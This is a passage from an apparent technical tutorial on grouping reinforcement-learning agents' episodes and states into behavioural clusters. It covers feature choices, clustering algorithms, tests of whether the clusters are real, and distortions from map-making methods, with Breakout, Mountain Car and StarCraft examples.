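When the sequences consist of states, the units of the state variables also affect the comparison. In the task Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley and sometimes must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain energy. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) started the car from states that span 1.75 units of position but only 0.14 units of velocity. Without rescaling, position would determine almost the whole distance between sequences, even though velocity distinguishes a car heading for the goal from one backing away at the bottom of the valley.

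Like counts and SGT, DTW on states works without access to the agent's network. *Learning from the Test* treats the agent as a closed box and mentions that the method could be used on proprietary agents.

### The choice of features is a hypothesis

The same three strings have now produced these distances:

| Representation | E1 to E2 | E1 to E3 | Closer to E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, $\gamma = 1$ | 0 | 1.41 | E2 |
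| Counts, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 1.68 | 0.72 | E3 |
| SGT, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.131 | 0.094 | E3 |
| SGT, $\kappa = 2$ | 0.028 | 0.045 | E2 |
| DTW | 6 | 0 | E3 |

(The sizes are comparable only within a row.)

An analyst who uses plain counts assumes that a strategy is defined by how often the agent takes each action. One who uses SGT assumes that it depends on which actions follow which others, within a range set by $\kappa$. DTW suits the view that a strategy is a route the agent can follow at any pace. All three hypotheses are reasonable, but the analyst adopts one before clustering, so the clusters cannot be evidence for it.

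The choice of features also builds in assumptions. The StarCraft feature extractor classes two forces as in melee range if they are within 5% of the largest possible distance on the board, as close if they are within 10%, and as far if they are beyond that. This feature therefore can't distinguish an agent that carefully keeps its army at 20% of that distance from one that stays at 60%. Sequeira and colleagues chose such categories so that people could read the resulting descriptions, and choosing them required knowledge of the game.

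A study of people suggests that these choices can matter more than the clustering algorithm. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a repeated game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. DTW picked out a group of players who switched sharply from high to low contributions, each at a different time. A round-by-round distance did not group them this way because it compares only what players did in the same round. With DTW, changing the clustering algorithm made only minor differences. The study's six clusters explained only 29.5% of the variation between players, so members of the same cluster could still behave quite differently.

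### Activations of a late layer

An analyst can take features from the trained network instead of choosing them by hand. She feeds the recorded states back into the network and saves the activations $h_t$ of a late layer at each step. Remman and Lekkas did this with the second-to-last layer of their Mountain Car policy, which has 64 units. A late layer is useful because it is close to the decision, so the network may already have dropped details of the input that don't affect the action.

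The result is still a sequence as long as the episode, with 64 numbers in place of each state. The analyst has to average it, align it or cut it into segments. Averaging, like counting, would lose the order of the steps.

Like saliency maps, the activations of a network without memory are the same whenever the input is the same, so two episodes that pass through the same frame can be distinguished only by their sequences.

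Activations preserve distinctions the network makes, including ones the analyst might never have thought of, but they omit anything the network doesn't compute, which may include facts about the game that a person would consider essential. Using them requires access to the network's weights, or at least a way to read out its layers. The method works best within one network, because unit 17 in one trained network generally doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another.

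### The agent's own value and confidence

*IxDRL* describes episodes by the agent's own estimates. Its measure of value at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{V}(t) = 2\,V_{[0,1]}(s_t) - 1,$$

where $V_{[0,1]}$ is the agent's value estimate, rescaled so that the lowest estimate in all the recordings becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. One exceptional episode can therefore shift the numbers for all the others. Confidence depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities over the $n$ available actions:

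$$\mathcal{C}(t) = 1 - 2J, \qquad J = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_a \pi(a|s_t)\log \pi(a|s_t).$$

If all actions are equally likely, $J = 1$ and confidence is −1. If the agent is certain to take one action, $J = 0$ and confidence is 1. Confidence can be negative even when the policy clearly favors one action. For example, a policy that gives one action a probability of 70% and three others 10% each scores about −0.36.

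Other measures track how fast the value estimate is rising, or how far the reward and the new estimate differ from what the previous estimate implied. "Riskiness" is the gap in value that HIGHLIGHTS uses to find important states. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, it is the gap in probability between the two most likely actions.

These measures describe how promising or uncertain a situation is by the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. They do not record the agent's behaviour, so two landings by entirely different routes could look the same if both showed steady confidence and rising value. Averaging the measures over an episode, as *IxDRL* does for Breakout, also loses their order. The earlier *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) kept the order by applying DTW to the sequences of measures.

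This method requires more access to the agent than any described so far, since the analyst needs the policy's probabilities and the value network. One measure, the agent's familiarity with a situation, also requires several learned models that predict the next state. Of the three agents in *IxDRL*, only the one that controlled a hopping robot had such models.

### Learned embeddings

A separate network can learn to summarise episodes. Ge and Sinha (2025), in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*, train one on states and actions, without rewards, to produce embeddings that reflect an agent's skills. Language-model agents' episodes consist largely of text, so researchers can start from ready-made text embeddings. *Divergent Paths* (2026) compares averaging these embeddings over a run with keeping the order of steps.

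Kang and Narasimhan (2026), in *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, treat an episode as a set of samples from an unknown rule that maps states to actions. They train one shared network $f$ that predicts an action from a state and a list $z$ of 64 numbers. For a new episode they freeze $f$ and search for the $z$ that best reproduces the recorded actions:

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_t \ell\big(f(s_t, z),\, a_t\big) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert^2.$$

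The loss $\ell$ measures the error of each prediction, and the last term keeps $z$ small. The sum can have any number of terms, so episodes can be any length. The order of the terms does not affect the sum, so the order of the steps is lost unless the states record it.

The aim is to identify which policy produced an episode without being told. Kang and Narasimhan point out that a network can take a shortcut, recognising a policy by the states it visits or how often it uses each action, without learning which action the policy takes in which state. In public recordings of simulated robots, policies of different skill often visited different states, so several methods could identify them by the states they visited alone. On harder recordings of the hopping robot, the new method still identified the policies perfectly, while others became less accurate. Its advantage was less clear elsewhere.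 On one synthetic test, its accuracy was 0.611 (standard deviation 0.110), compared with 0.489 (standard deviation 0.220) for a plain histogram of 64 kinds of state-action pair. On chess, it did worse than some of the other methods.

This embedding is meant to identify the policy, but one policy can produce several strategies, as the StarCraft rules showed. If the embedding captured only which policy produced an episode, every episode of one agent would have the same $z$, and the direct attack and the Starport plan would be indistinguishable. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) averages over episodes to get a single vector per policy. That suits its purpose of helping users choose between policies, but if an agent uses two strategies equally often, the average lies between them and may resemble neither.

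Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also want to group episodes by policy, and they warn that ordinary embeddings may group them by task or environment instead. By their criterion, two episodes with different actions in the same state cannot come from one deterministic policy. Suppose E1, E2 and E3 all begin in the same state of a deterministic game. E2 has a different first action from the other two. E1 and E3 have the same first three actions and so reach the same state, where E1 continues with B and E3 with A. All three must therefore come from different policies, even though DTW puts E1 and E3 at distance 0. If the episodes never shared a state, a single policy could have produced all three. Hu and colleagues prove that this kind of grouping can have several equally valid solutions.

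### Why activations and behaviour can disagree

Clusters of activations often do not match clusters of behaviour, even when both come from the same episodes and neither analysis contains a mistake.

Different activations can lead to the same action. Suppose the output layer computes a single number, such as how hard to accelerate, from 64 activations:

$$a = w \cdot h + b.$$

Changing $h$ in a direction orthogonal to the weights $w$ does not change the action, and 63 of the 64 independent directions are orthogonal to $w$. Two groups of states can therefore be far apart in activation space even though the agent does the same thing in both. The difference may still be meaningful. For example, the Breakout agents that relied on hint pixels played like the control agents, although their networks used different information.

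Similar activations can also lead to different actions. The usual distance weights all 64 units equally, but the output layer may give some far more weight than others. A small difference in a heavily weighted unit can then change the action from accelerating right to accelerating left. When Remman and Lekkas clustered the 64 activations directly, some of their 17 clusters appeared to contain several kinds of behaviour. Compressing the activations to 13 numbers first gave 42 finer clusters, so the number of clusters depended on the compression as well as the policy.

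Finally, even similar actions can have very different results, because their effects accumulate. A car that accelerates slightly less may fail to reach the top of the hill and roll all the way back. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (Fraschini, Tenedini et al., 2026) discusses this problem for whole policies, which it compares by occupancy, the share of time each policy spends in each state. A known upper bound on the difference between two policies' occupancies is $H$ times the largest difference between their action probabilities in any one state, where $H$ is the number of steps and both differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 1,000 times that largest difference, so it allows policies that make nearly identical decisions to visit quite different states. Clusters of activations at single steps can miss this because each $h_t$ comes before its consequences,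 whereas a record of the states includes them.

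## Forming the groups and testing whether they are real

A clustering algorithm can group episodes once each episode has an embedding or each pair has a distance. Different algorithms form different groups from the same input, and most return groups even when the data has none.

Suppose an analyst describes each of six games of Breakout by one number, the time at which the ball first breaks through the wall. The times are 10, 11, 14, 15, 30 and 31 seconds. One person might see two groups, early and late, while another might split the early games and see three.

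### k-means

k-means starts with $k$ centres, often $k$ items picked at random. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With $k = 2$ and starting centres at 10 and 11, the first round leaves the game at 10 alone and puts the other five together, with an average of 20.2. The games at 11, 14 and 15 are closer to 10 than to 20.2, so they switch groups in the second round. The centres move to 12.5 and 30.5, and the groups stop changing.

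No round can increase the inertia, the sum of squared distances between the items and their nearest centres $\mu_j$:

$$H_k = \sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2.$$

The procedure can still stop at a grouping that isn't the best one. With $k = 3$ and starting centres at 10, 30 and 31, the four early games form one group and the two late games each form their own. This grouping has an inertia of 17, while dividing the games into three pairs would give 1.5. Analysts therefore run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest inertia.

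K-means squares distances, so large ones add disproportionately to the total it minimises. It also counts distance equally in all directions, and so tends to form round groups of roughly equal size. Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, adds that k-means is better at keeping groups compact than at finding gaps between them, and that outliers can affect it strongly. For example, if a seventh game broke through at 60 seconds, the best two groups would be that game alone and the other six together.

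### Merging from the bottom up

Hierarchical agglomerative clustering begins with every item in a group of its own. It merges the two closest groups, then the next two, until only one group is left. A linkage rule defines the distance between groups. Single linkage uses their two closest members, complete linkage their two farthest, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. In the Breakout example, all three rules first join the pairs that are one second apart, and then differ:

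| Linkage | Distance at which the early pairs merge | Distance at which early and late games merge |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 15 |
| Average | 4 | 18 |
| Complete | 5 | 21 |

A fourth rule, Ward's, makes the merge that raises the inertia least, so it favours much the same groups as k-means. Single linkage can follow long, thin or curved groups, but it can also join two separate groups through a few items that lie between them. Complete linkage favours compact groups. Hennig considers both single and complete linkage too extreme for many applications.

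The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at a chosen distance to get groups. The method needs only pairwise distances, so it works well with DTW, whereas k-means would need a way to average episodes of different lengths.

*Learning from the Test* shows how much the clusters depend on where the tree is cut. The researchers looked for starting states from which their agent did worse than a second agent trained on recordings of the first. They called each such state a bug and clustered the first agent's trajectories from these states by DTW. They cut the tree at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 of the largest merge distance. The table gives averages over five runs, with the number of bugs the researchers reported for their standard setup.

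| Task | Bugs | Patterns at 0.10 | At 0.20 | At 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 105.6 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 3,752.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,738.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

MountainCar has three or four patterns at every cut, which makes its count fairly credible. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the count falls from about 100 to about 4 depending on the cut. If the clustered trajectories are the ones in the bug count, almost every trajectory of the two-legged Walker2D robot is its own pattern at a cut of 0.10. At 0.30 there are still 445 patterns, averaging 3.5 trajectories each, which are hard to describe as recurring strategies.

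With a relative threshold, a few very unusual trajectories can also reduce the number of groups found among all the others. In the Breakout example with single linkage, a cut at 0.10 of the largest merge distance gives three groups. If the two late games had come at 300 and 301 seconds, the same relative cut would give two, even though the early games had not changed.

### Dense regions and noise

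DBSCAN groups items that are crowded together. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. An item with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core item, and core items within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. An item with too few neighbours that lies within the radius of a core item is a border item of that core item's cluster. All other items are noise and belong to no cluster.

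With a radius of 3 seconds and a minimum of two neighbours, the games at 11 and 14 are core items, and those at 10 and 15 are border items. The games at 30 and 31 have only one neighbour each, so they are noise. If the minimum were one neighbour, they would form a second cluster. An agent's rare strategy can therefore be labelled as noise if the analyst has recorded too few examples of it.

DBSCAN's clusters can have any shape or size, and the analyst doesn't have to set how many there are. But Hennig notes that choosing the radius is often no easier than choosing the number of clusters, and that density tends to be low everywhere in high-dimensional spaces. DBSCAN also has trouble when some clusters are much denser than others. HDBSCAN solves this with a hierarchical procedure that takes more computation, according to *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026).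 In effect, it considers clusters at all radii and keeps those that persist over a wide range.

Remman and Lekkas clustered their Mountain Car agent's trajectories with TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory into line segments at points of rapid change and then groups the segments with a modified DBSCAN. To count as core, a segment had to have more neighbours than the average number, rounded up. The algorithm left many segments as noise. The researchers then assigned each of these to the cluster with the closest segments, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. This gives a complete map of the agent's behaviour, but the reassigned segments are weaker evidence that the agent behaves consistently in those parts of the map.

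### Spectral clustering and the eigengap

Spectral clustering treats items as points in a network and links those that are similar. If $W$ contains the weights of the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total weight of each item's links, the algorithm computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the network. Linking games less than 2 seconds apart gives three separate pairs, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2. In real networks, weak links usually join the pieces and some of the zeros become small positive numbers, so the analyst looks for the largest jump between one eigenvalue and the next, called the eigengap. In the game example, it comes after the third eigenvalue, which suggests three clusters. The algorithm then describes each item by its entries in the first three eigenvectors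 and usually runs k-means on those entries.

If the analyst instead links games up to 5 seconds apart, the four early games are all linked to each other. The eigenvalues become 0, 0, 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 2, and the eigengap suggests two clusters. The suggested number of clusters therefore depends on how the analyst chooses to link games. Hennig notes that results sometimes depend strongly on how the weights are computed. Spectral clustering can find rings, curves and other flexible shapes, as long as neighbours connect the items in them. A single stray item is also less likely to join separate groups than with single linkage.

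### Dirichlet process mixtures

A mixture model assumes that each cluster's items come from a probability distribution, often a Gaussian, which gives elliptical clusters. A Dirichlet process mixture also leaves the number of clusters open. If it has already placed $n$ items, the prior probabilities for the next one are

$$P(\text{join cluster } j) = \frac{n_j}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{start a new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha},$$

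where $n_j$ is the size of cluster $j$. The algorithm weights these probabilities by how well the item fits each cluster, and reassigns all the items many times.

The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects the expected number of clusters even before there is any data. For 1,000 episodes, that number is about 7.5 with $\alpha = 1$ and about 27 with $\alpha = 5$. Cluster sizes are also expected to be very uneven, because an episode is more likely to join a larger cluster. This unevenness is an assumption, though it may suit an agent with one main strategy and several rare ones.

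Mixture models don't require gaps between clusters. Hennig warns that two Gaussians can overlap so much that their sum has a single peak, yet the usual criteria for choosing the number of clusters will still select two if there is enough data. When the data doesn't exactly follow the assumed distributions, these criteria select more and more clusters as the dataset grows.

### Choosing the number of groups

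With k-means or a hierarchical tree, analysts often compute a score for several numbers of groups and keep the highest. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the standard definition of the silhouette score. For item $i$, let $a(i)$ be the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and $b(i)$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

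$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}},$$

and the score of a partition is the average over all items. It ranges from −1 to 1. An item alone in its cluster scores 0.

The Calinski–Harabasz score compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them:

$$CH = \frac{B/(k-1)}{H_k/(n-k)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $B$ is the amount by which splitting the data into $k$ clusters reduces the inertia.

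With two groups, the game at 14 seconds is on average 2.67 seconds from the other early games and 16.5 seconds from the late ones, so $S = 0.84$. With three groups, it is 1 second from the other game in its group, but the nearest other group is only 3.5 seconds away on average, so $S$ falls to 0.71.

| Groups | Average silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|
| Two: 10, 11, 14, 15 / 30, 31 | 0.87 | 99 |
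| Three: 10, 11 / 14, 15 / 30, 31 | 0.81 | 448 |

The silhouette score is highest with two groups, and the Calinski–Harabasz score is highest with three. Neither result is wrong, because the small gap between the early pairs lowers the silhouette score, while the very small spread within each pair raises the Calinski–Harabasz score.

The scores can disagree more widely on larger datasets. In *The elbow statistic*, Pérez-Reche (2026) drew 200 points from three overlapping groups in two dimensions. The Calinski–Harabasz score was highest at nine clusters and the silhouette at two. This draw was unlucky, since across 100 such datasets the two scores gave the correct number 70 and 64 times, respectively. The Davies–Bouldin index, another common score, did so only once, but this may not be a fair test because the paper describes choosing its maximum, and low values normally indicate a good partition.

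Hennig argues that each of these scores defines what the best number of clusters means, rather than estimating a true number. The researcher has to decide which definition suits the purpose.

### Groups from structureless data

k-means returns $k$ groups because the analyst asked for $k$. That alone would not matter if the result looked bad whenever the data had no groups, but it often looks good.

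Suppose the breakthrough times are spread evenly between 0 and 60 seconds. The best split into two groups is at 30 seconds. Each group is half as wide as the whole range, so the average squared distance from its own centre is a quarter as large, and the inertia falls by 75%. The average silhouette is about 0.63. An analyst could report a large drop in inertia, a respectable silhouette score and two groups with very different averages, even though the data have no gap.

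The silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz scores cannot show that the data form only one group, because they are undefined when there is just one. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) notes that many clustering algorithms divide even homogeneous data, so analysts have to test the groups afterwards.

### Comparison with data that has no groups

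One such test applies the same procedure to artificial data without groups and checks whether the real data gives a clearly stronger result. Pérez-Reche's version looks for an elbow, the point at which adding more clusters stops reducing the inertia much. It divides the reduction gained by going to $k$ clusters by the reduction gained from one more:

$$\delta_k = \frac{H_{k-1} - H_k}{H_k - H_{k+1}} - 1.$$

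For the six games, $\delta_2 = 26$ and $\delta_3 = 31$, so both levels of grouping are visible. The analyst then generates, say, 200 reference datasets of the same size, with points spread evenly over the range of each variable. The p-value for $k$ is the share of reference datasets whose $\delta_k$ is at least as large as the $\delta_k$ of the real data. Finally, the analyst corrects for having tested many values of $k$.

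Pérez-Reche tried this and other tests on 100 evenly spread two-dimensional datasets. His test found a significant grouping in 22 of them without the correction and in 3 with it. Another test, SigClust, compares the data with a single Gaussian. It rejected the single Gaussian for only 2 of 100 Gaussian datasets, but for 73 of the evenly spread ones, which had no groups but were not Gaussian either.

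A significant result therefore only shows that the data differs from the comparison data in some way. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) likewise notes that a non-significant result clearly means no evidence of clustering, but the meaning of a significant one depends on whether the comparison model captures everything about the data except the clusters.

This is a serious problem for states and activations recorded from an agent. A car's position changes little from one step to the next, so the recorded states lie along continuous curves. Scattered random points don't, so almost any recording will differ from them. Hennig mentions this kind of dependence over time as one reason to use a more complex comparison model. For an agent, the analyst could compare against recordings of random or untrained policies in the same environment, whose trajectories are also continuous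 and subject to the same physics.

Another option is to shuffle the data, for example by reassigning each feature's values at random among the episodes. This preserves the distribution of every feature but destroys the links between features. If early breakthroughs usually go with long games, shuffling removes that relationship, so the test may detect a simple correlation rather than groups. If the breakthrough times alone form two clear groups, shuffling preserves them, and the test may miss them. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) warns that very small samples offer too few permutations. That is a problem with expensive biological samples, but usually not with simulated agents, because the analyst can record more episodes.

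### Resampling, new seeds and other representations

Groups that depend on a handful of episodes deserve little trust. To check for this, the analyst can cluster random subsets of the episodes, or add slight noise to the embeddings, and see whether the same groups appear. She should also repeat the clustering with new random seeds, since k-means can converge to a poor solution from some starting points.

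The Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree. It is the share of item pairs that both clusterings group together or both separate. The two-group and three-group partitions of the six Breakout games agree on 11 of 15 pairs, so the index is 0.73. Because some agreement occurs by chance, analysts usually report the adjusted Rand index, which averages 0 for unrelated clusterings and equals 1 for identical ones. For these two partitions, it is 0.44.

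One cluster may reappear in every subset of the data while the rest keep changing, and a single average stability score would hide this. Even perfect stability doesn't show that the groups are real. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. k-means with $k = 2$ cuts the rectangle across the middle nearly every time, and only points near the cut switch clusters.

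Repeating the analysis with a different representation can help, but only if the representations differ enough. Hennig considers agreement between k-means and Ward's method weak evidence because the methods are so similar. The same would apply to agreement between activations from two neighbouring layers. Finding the same group in both the activations and the record of the agent's actions would be more informative. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a real strategy that depends on the order of actions could show up with DTW but not with plain counts.

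A stricter test uses data collected separately. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) examines whether clusters found in one study also appear in another. An analyst could do the same with two batches of episodes by clustering each batch, assigning the second batch's episodes to the nearest cluster centres from the first, and checking whether these assignments match the second batch's own clusters. If the batches came from separately trained agents, the comparison would instead test whether training tends to produce the same strategies.

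### Held-out episodes and known labels

If a cluster corresponds to a strategy, knowing which cluster an episode belongs to should help predict something that wasn't used to form the clusters. For example, an analyst could cluster games by their first minute, assign new games to those clusters, and predict which side of the wall the agent will clear next. The prediction has to be more accurate than one based on the current screen alone. Otherwise, the cluster may just be a rough description of where the bricks are.

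Testing the clusters on the features used to form them cannot show whether they are real. Splitting the evenly spread breakthrough times in half gives two groups that average 15 and 45 seconds, and that difference is highly significant on any standard test.

An analyst can also test the method against known labels by mixing episodes from several policies, hiding which policy produced each one, and checking whether the method groups the episodes by policy.

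Kang and Narasimhan tested their embeddings in this way and used policy labels only after training. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates the policies with flat boundaries in the embedding space. They also checked whether an embedding's nearest neighbours came from the same policy. On the original recordings of the hopping robot, all four main methods had a probe accuracy of 1.000. On the hardest recordings, about 20 times the original scale, their method still scored 1.000, while the others scored 0.763, 0.618 and 0.500. These are averages over only two random seeds. The method that scored 0.763 predicted the robot's actions slightly better than theirs, so predicting actions well doesn't guarantee an embedding that identifies the policy.

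Results on human data were mixed. Kang and Narasimhan tried to identify Formula One drivers from car data, holding out the Monaco Grand Prix as an unfamiliar track. Their probe had the highest accuracy, 0.190 against 0.151, but was still wrong about four times out of five. On the task of identifying people operating a robot arm, their method scored 0.500 and one competing method scored 1.000.

These scores measure whether the embedding contains the policy's identity. They don't show that clustering would find it, because the probe uses labels to learn which differences matter. Embeddings of races might separate drivers along one direction and tracks along another. If the differences between tracks are larger, a probe could still identify the driver, while k-means would group the races by track.

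### Maps that create or distort groups

Many researchers present clusters as separate groups of points on a two-dimensional map, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. These methods are designed to keep neighbouring points together, but doing so can change everything else about how the points are arranged.

t-SNE turns the distances from each item $i$ into probabilities that each other item $j$ is its neighbour,

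$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. It then arranges the items on the plane so that similar probabilities, calculated from distances on the map, match these as closely as possible.

Bergam and colleagues show that adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. The constant multiplies each exponential by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels in the fraction, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them. Adding 10,000 to each makes them 10,001 and 10,009. All distances are now equal to within 0.04%, and there are practically no groups left, yet t-SNE can draw exactly the same islands.

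A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. Tiny changes in the data can also alter the map completely. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE drew very different maps depending on the changes. In another test, they added one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the map.

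These examples are artificial, and earlier work proved that t-SNE does show well-separated, roughly spherical groups as separate clusters. But t-SNE maps are least stable when the distances between points are nearly equal, as they tend to be in high-dimensional data. Distances between embeddings with 64 or 10,000 entries may well be that close to equal.

The proofs cover only t-SNE, so the evidence for UMAP comes from practice. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* notes that UMAP can produce false structures and too many clusters when used carelessly. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows maps of the same data, made with the same settings, that contain different artefacts because the algorithm is partly random. It adds that a map free of artefacts may not exist.

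*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods on a three-dimensional model of a mammoth, which is a single connected object. t-SNE split it into false clusters. UMAP did better but still had trouble with the overall shape. Both methods preserve local structure (which items are neighbours) at the expense of global structure (how distant parts relate to each other).

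PaCMAP, developed by Wang and colleagues, aims to preserve both. Like the other methods, it pulls neighbours together and pushes distant items apart. It also uses "mid-near" pairs. For each item, it picks six others at random, pairs the item with the second closest of them and pulls the pair together. This gives the map some information about medium distances and kept the mammoth in one piece. Still, Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that every method of drawing data in a fixed, small number of dimensions, including PaCMAP, misrepresents neighbours for almost all datasets.

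Remman and Lekkas used PaCMAP to compress their activations to 13 numbers, which should distort them less than compressing to two. But they chose PaCMAP's most important setting by making many two-dimensional maps and picking the one that separated the data most clearly while keeping the trajectories in order. Choosing a setting because it shows clear groups makes the groups more likely to come from the setting rather than from the data. A fairer test would put comparison data without groups through the same steps, including the choice of the clearest map.

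### Situations or choices

Even stable and statistically significant clusters may describe where the episodes began and reveal little about the agent. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the starting state $s_0$ fixes the whole trajectory:

$$\tau = F(s_0).$$

If the agent and environment are deterministic, the starting state determines the whole trajectory, so any clustering of trajectories is also a clustering of starting states. Remman and Lekkas started their car from 100 points on an even grid of positions and speeds and removed the randomness from its actions. *Learning from the Test* also assumes a deterministic agent and environment for its main experiments. Its search for bugs favoured starts that led to unfamiliar states, so the number of patterns partly reflects how widely it searched.

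In Mountain Car, a car without enough energy to climb the hill has to roll back first, whatever its policy. Most of the difference between a cluster of direct climbs and a cluster of detours therefore comes from the hill, though an analyst might mistake the two clusters for two strategies. The split depends much on the agent's choices only when the car has close to the energy it needs, where a single action can decide whether a direct climb succeeds. Remman and Lekkas concentrated on this region.

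Matching the starts can separate the two explanations. If the policy or the environment involves chance, the analyst can run many episodes from each start and see how often they land in the same cluster. The share of the variation in clusters that the starts account for is

$$1 - \frac{H(C \mid S_0)}{H(C)},$$

where $H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster labels, a measure of how uncertain they are, and $H(C \mid S_0)$ is what remains once the start is known. Suppose there are two equally common clusters. If every start always leads to the same one, the share is 100%. If every start leads to its usual cluster in nine runs out of ten, the share is 53%, and the remaining variation must come from chance in the policy or the environment. The researchers behind *Learning from the Test* ran each agent five times from every start in a windy version of the Hopper task, in order to compare rewards. Recordings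 like these would also allow this calculation.

An analyst who has only old recordings can pair episodes with nearly identical starts and check whether the groups still differ within the pairs.

Repeated runs of a deterministic agent from the same start add no information. The analyst can instead run a different policy from the same starts, such as one that always accelerates in the direction the car is already moving. If both policies produce the same groups, the groups probably reflect differences between the starting situations. If a group appears only with the trained agent, that agent's policy must contribute to it.

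Groups that are strongly linked to the start can still reflect a strategy, so it is important to compare with another policy. In the StarCraft task, the map almost fully determines whether the army attacks directly or captures the Starport first, so the starts would account for nearly all the variation between those two groups. But a policy that ignored side buildings would never produce the Starport group on the same maps.

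## Grouping the states an agent passes through

If an analyst clusters single states, each episode passes through many clusters, and a strategy can appear as a route between them. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used this idea to study DQN agents that played Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman.

### Three games on a map

The researchers recorded 120,000 states per game. For each state they saved the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer, along with the value estimates and the screen. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most, reduced the 512 numbers to 50. t-SNE then turned the 50 numbers into a position on a map.

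At first, the researchers grouped the states by hand. They coloured the points on a t-SNE map by features extracted from the screen, such as the ball's position or the oxygen level, and looked for regions whose states had something in common. They could click on a point to see its frame and saliency map, and a three-dimensional version of the map showed the agent's moves from state to state as arrows. t-SNE can create false groups or hide real ones, so the clusters on the map are weak evidence by themselves, and the findings rest mainly on the features and the arrows.

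In Breakout, clusters 1 to 3 contain the states in which the agent digs a tunnel through the left side of the wall. The ball is heading for the tunnel in cluster 1, is on the right of the screen in cluster 2, and is bouncing back from the tunnel in cluster 3. Once the agent enters these clusters, it does not leave them until the tunnel is finished, and its value estimate rises as the bricks in the tunnel disappear. It then moves, always through the same point on the map, to clusters 4 to 7, which differ in whether the ball is above or below the remaining bricks. Zahavy and colleagues call the digging an option, the usual term in hierarchical reinforcement learning for a behaviour with its own starting and stopping conditions.

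Atrey and colleagues' experiment with mirrored walls didn't settle whether Breakout agents have a tunnelling strategy, but the map shows that this one does. However, part of the order of the states comes from the game's rules. Bricks don't grow back, so any agent that breaks through the wall goes from states without a tunnel to states with one, and can't go back until it has cleared the screen. Digging on the left and continuing until it gets through comes from the agent itself.

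Cluster 7 exists because an emulator bug sometimes lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. These states form their own cluster, and the network's value estimates for them are as high as those for a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents how the game works and not just the pixels. But the ball's position above the wall is also visible in the pixels, so a network that had only learned to value that position could produce the same cluster.

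In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing without a diver costs a life. The map divided the states by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. With a diver, the agent followed a refuelling path, joining it at the beginning if it had plenty of oxygen and further along if it had less. It kept shooting until the oxygen was critically low, then rose to the surface through a single exit cluster. A second refuelling area contained less sensible trips, in which the agent surfaced before it had used up its oxygen.

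In one frame, the saliency map highlighted a diver while the agent was shooting at it. The researchers concluded that the agent sometimes treated divers as enemies, the claim that Atrey and colleagues thought no experiment could refute. The agent's value estimates did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board, which is separate evidence that something was wrong. The agent also never collected more than two divers, although the game rewards rescues only after six. All this fits an agent that never learned what divers are for, but it doesn't show that the agent confuses them with enemies.

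In Pacman, the clusters matched particular patterns of remaining bricks. The agent collected the four bonus bricks in a fixed order (bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left) and at specific times. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a policy based on locations, much like a route through a maze. However, the agent took few random actions, so many of the recorded games may have been near copies of each other, which weakens the regularity across games as evidence.

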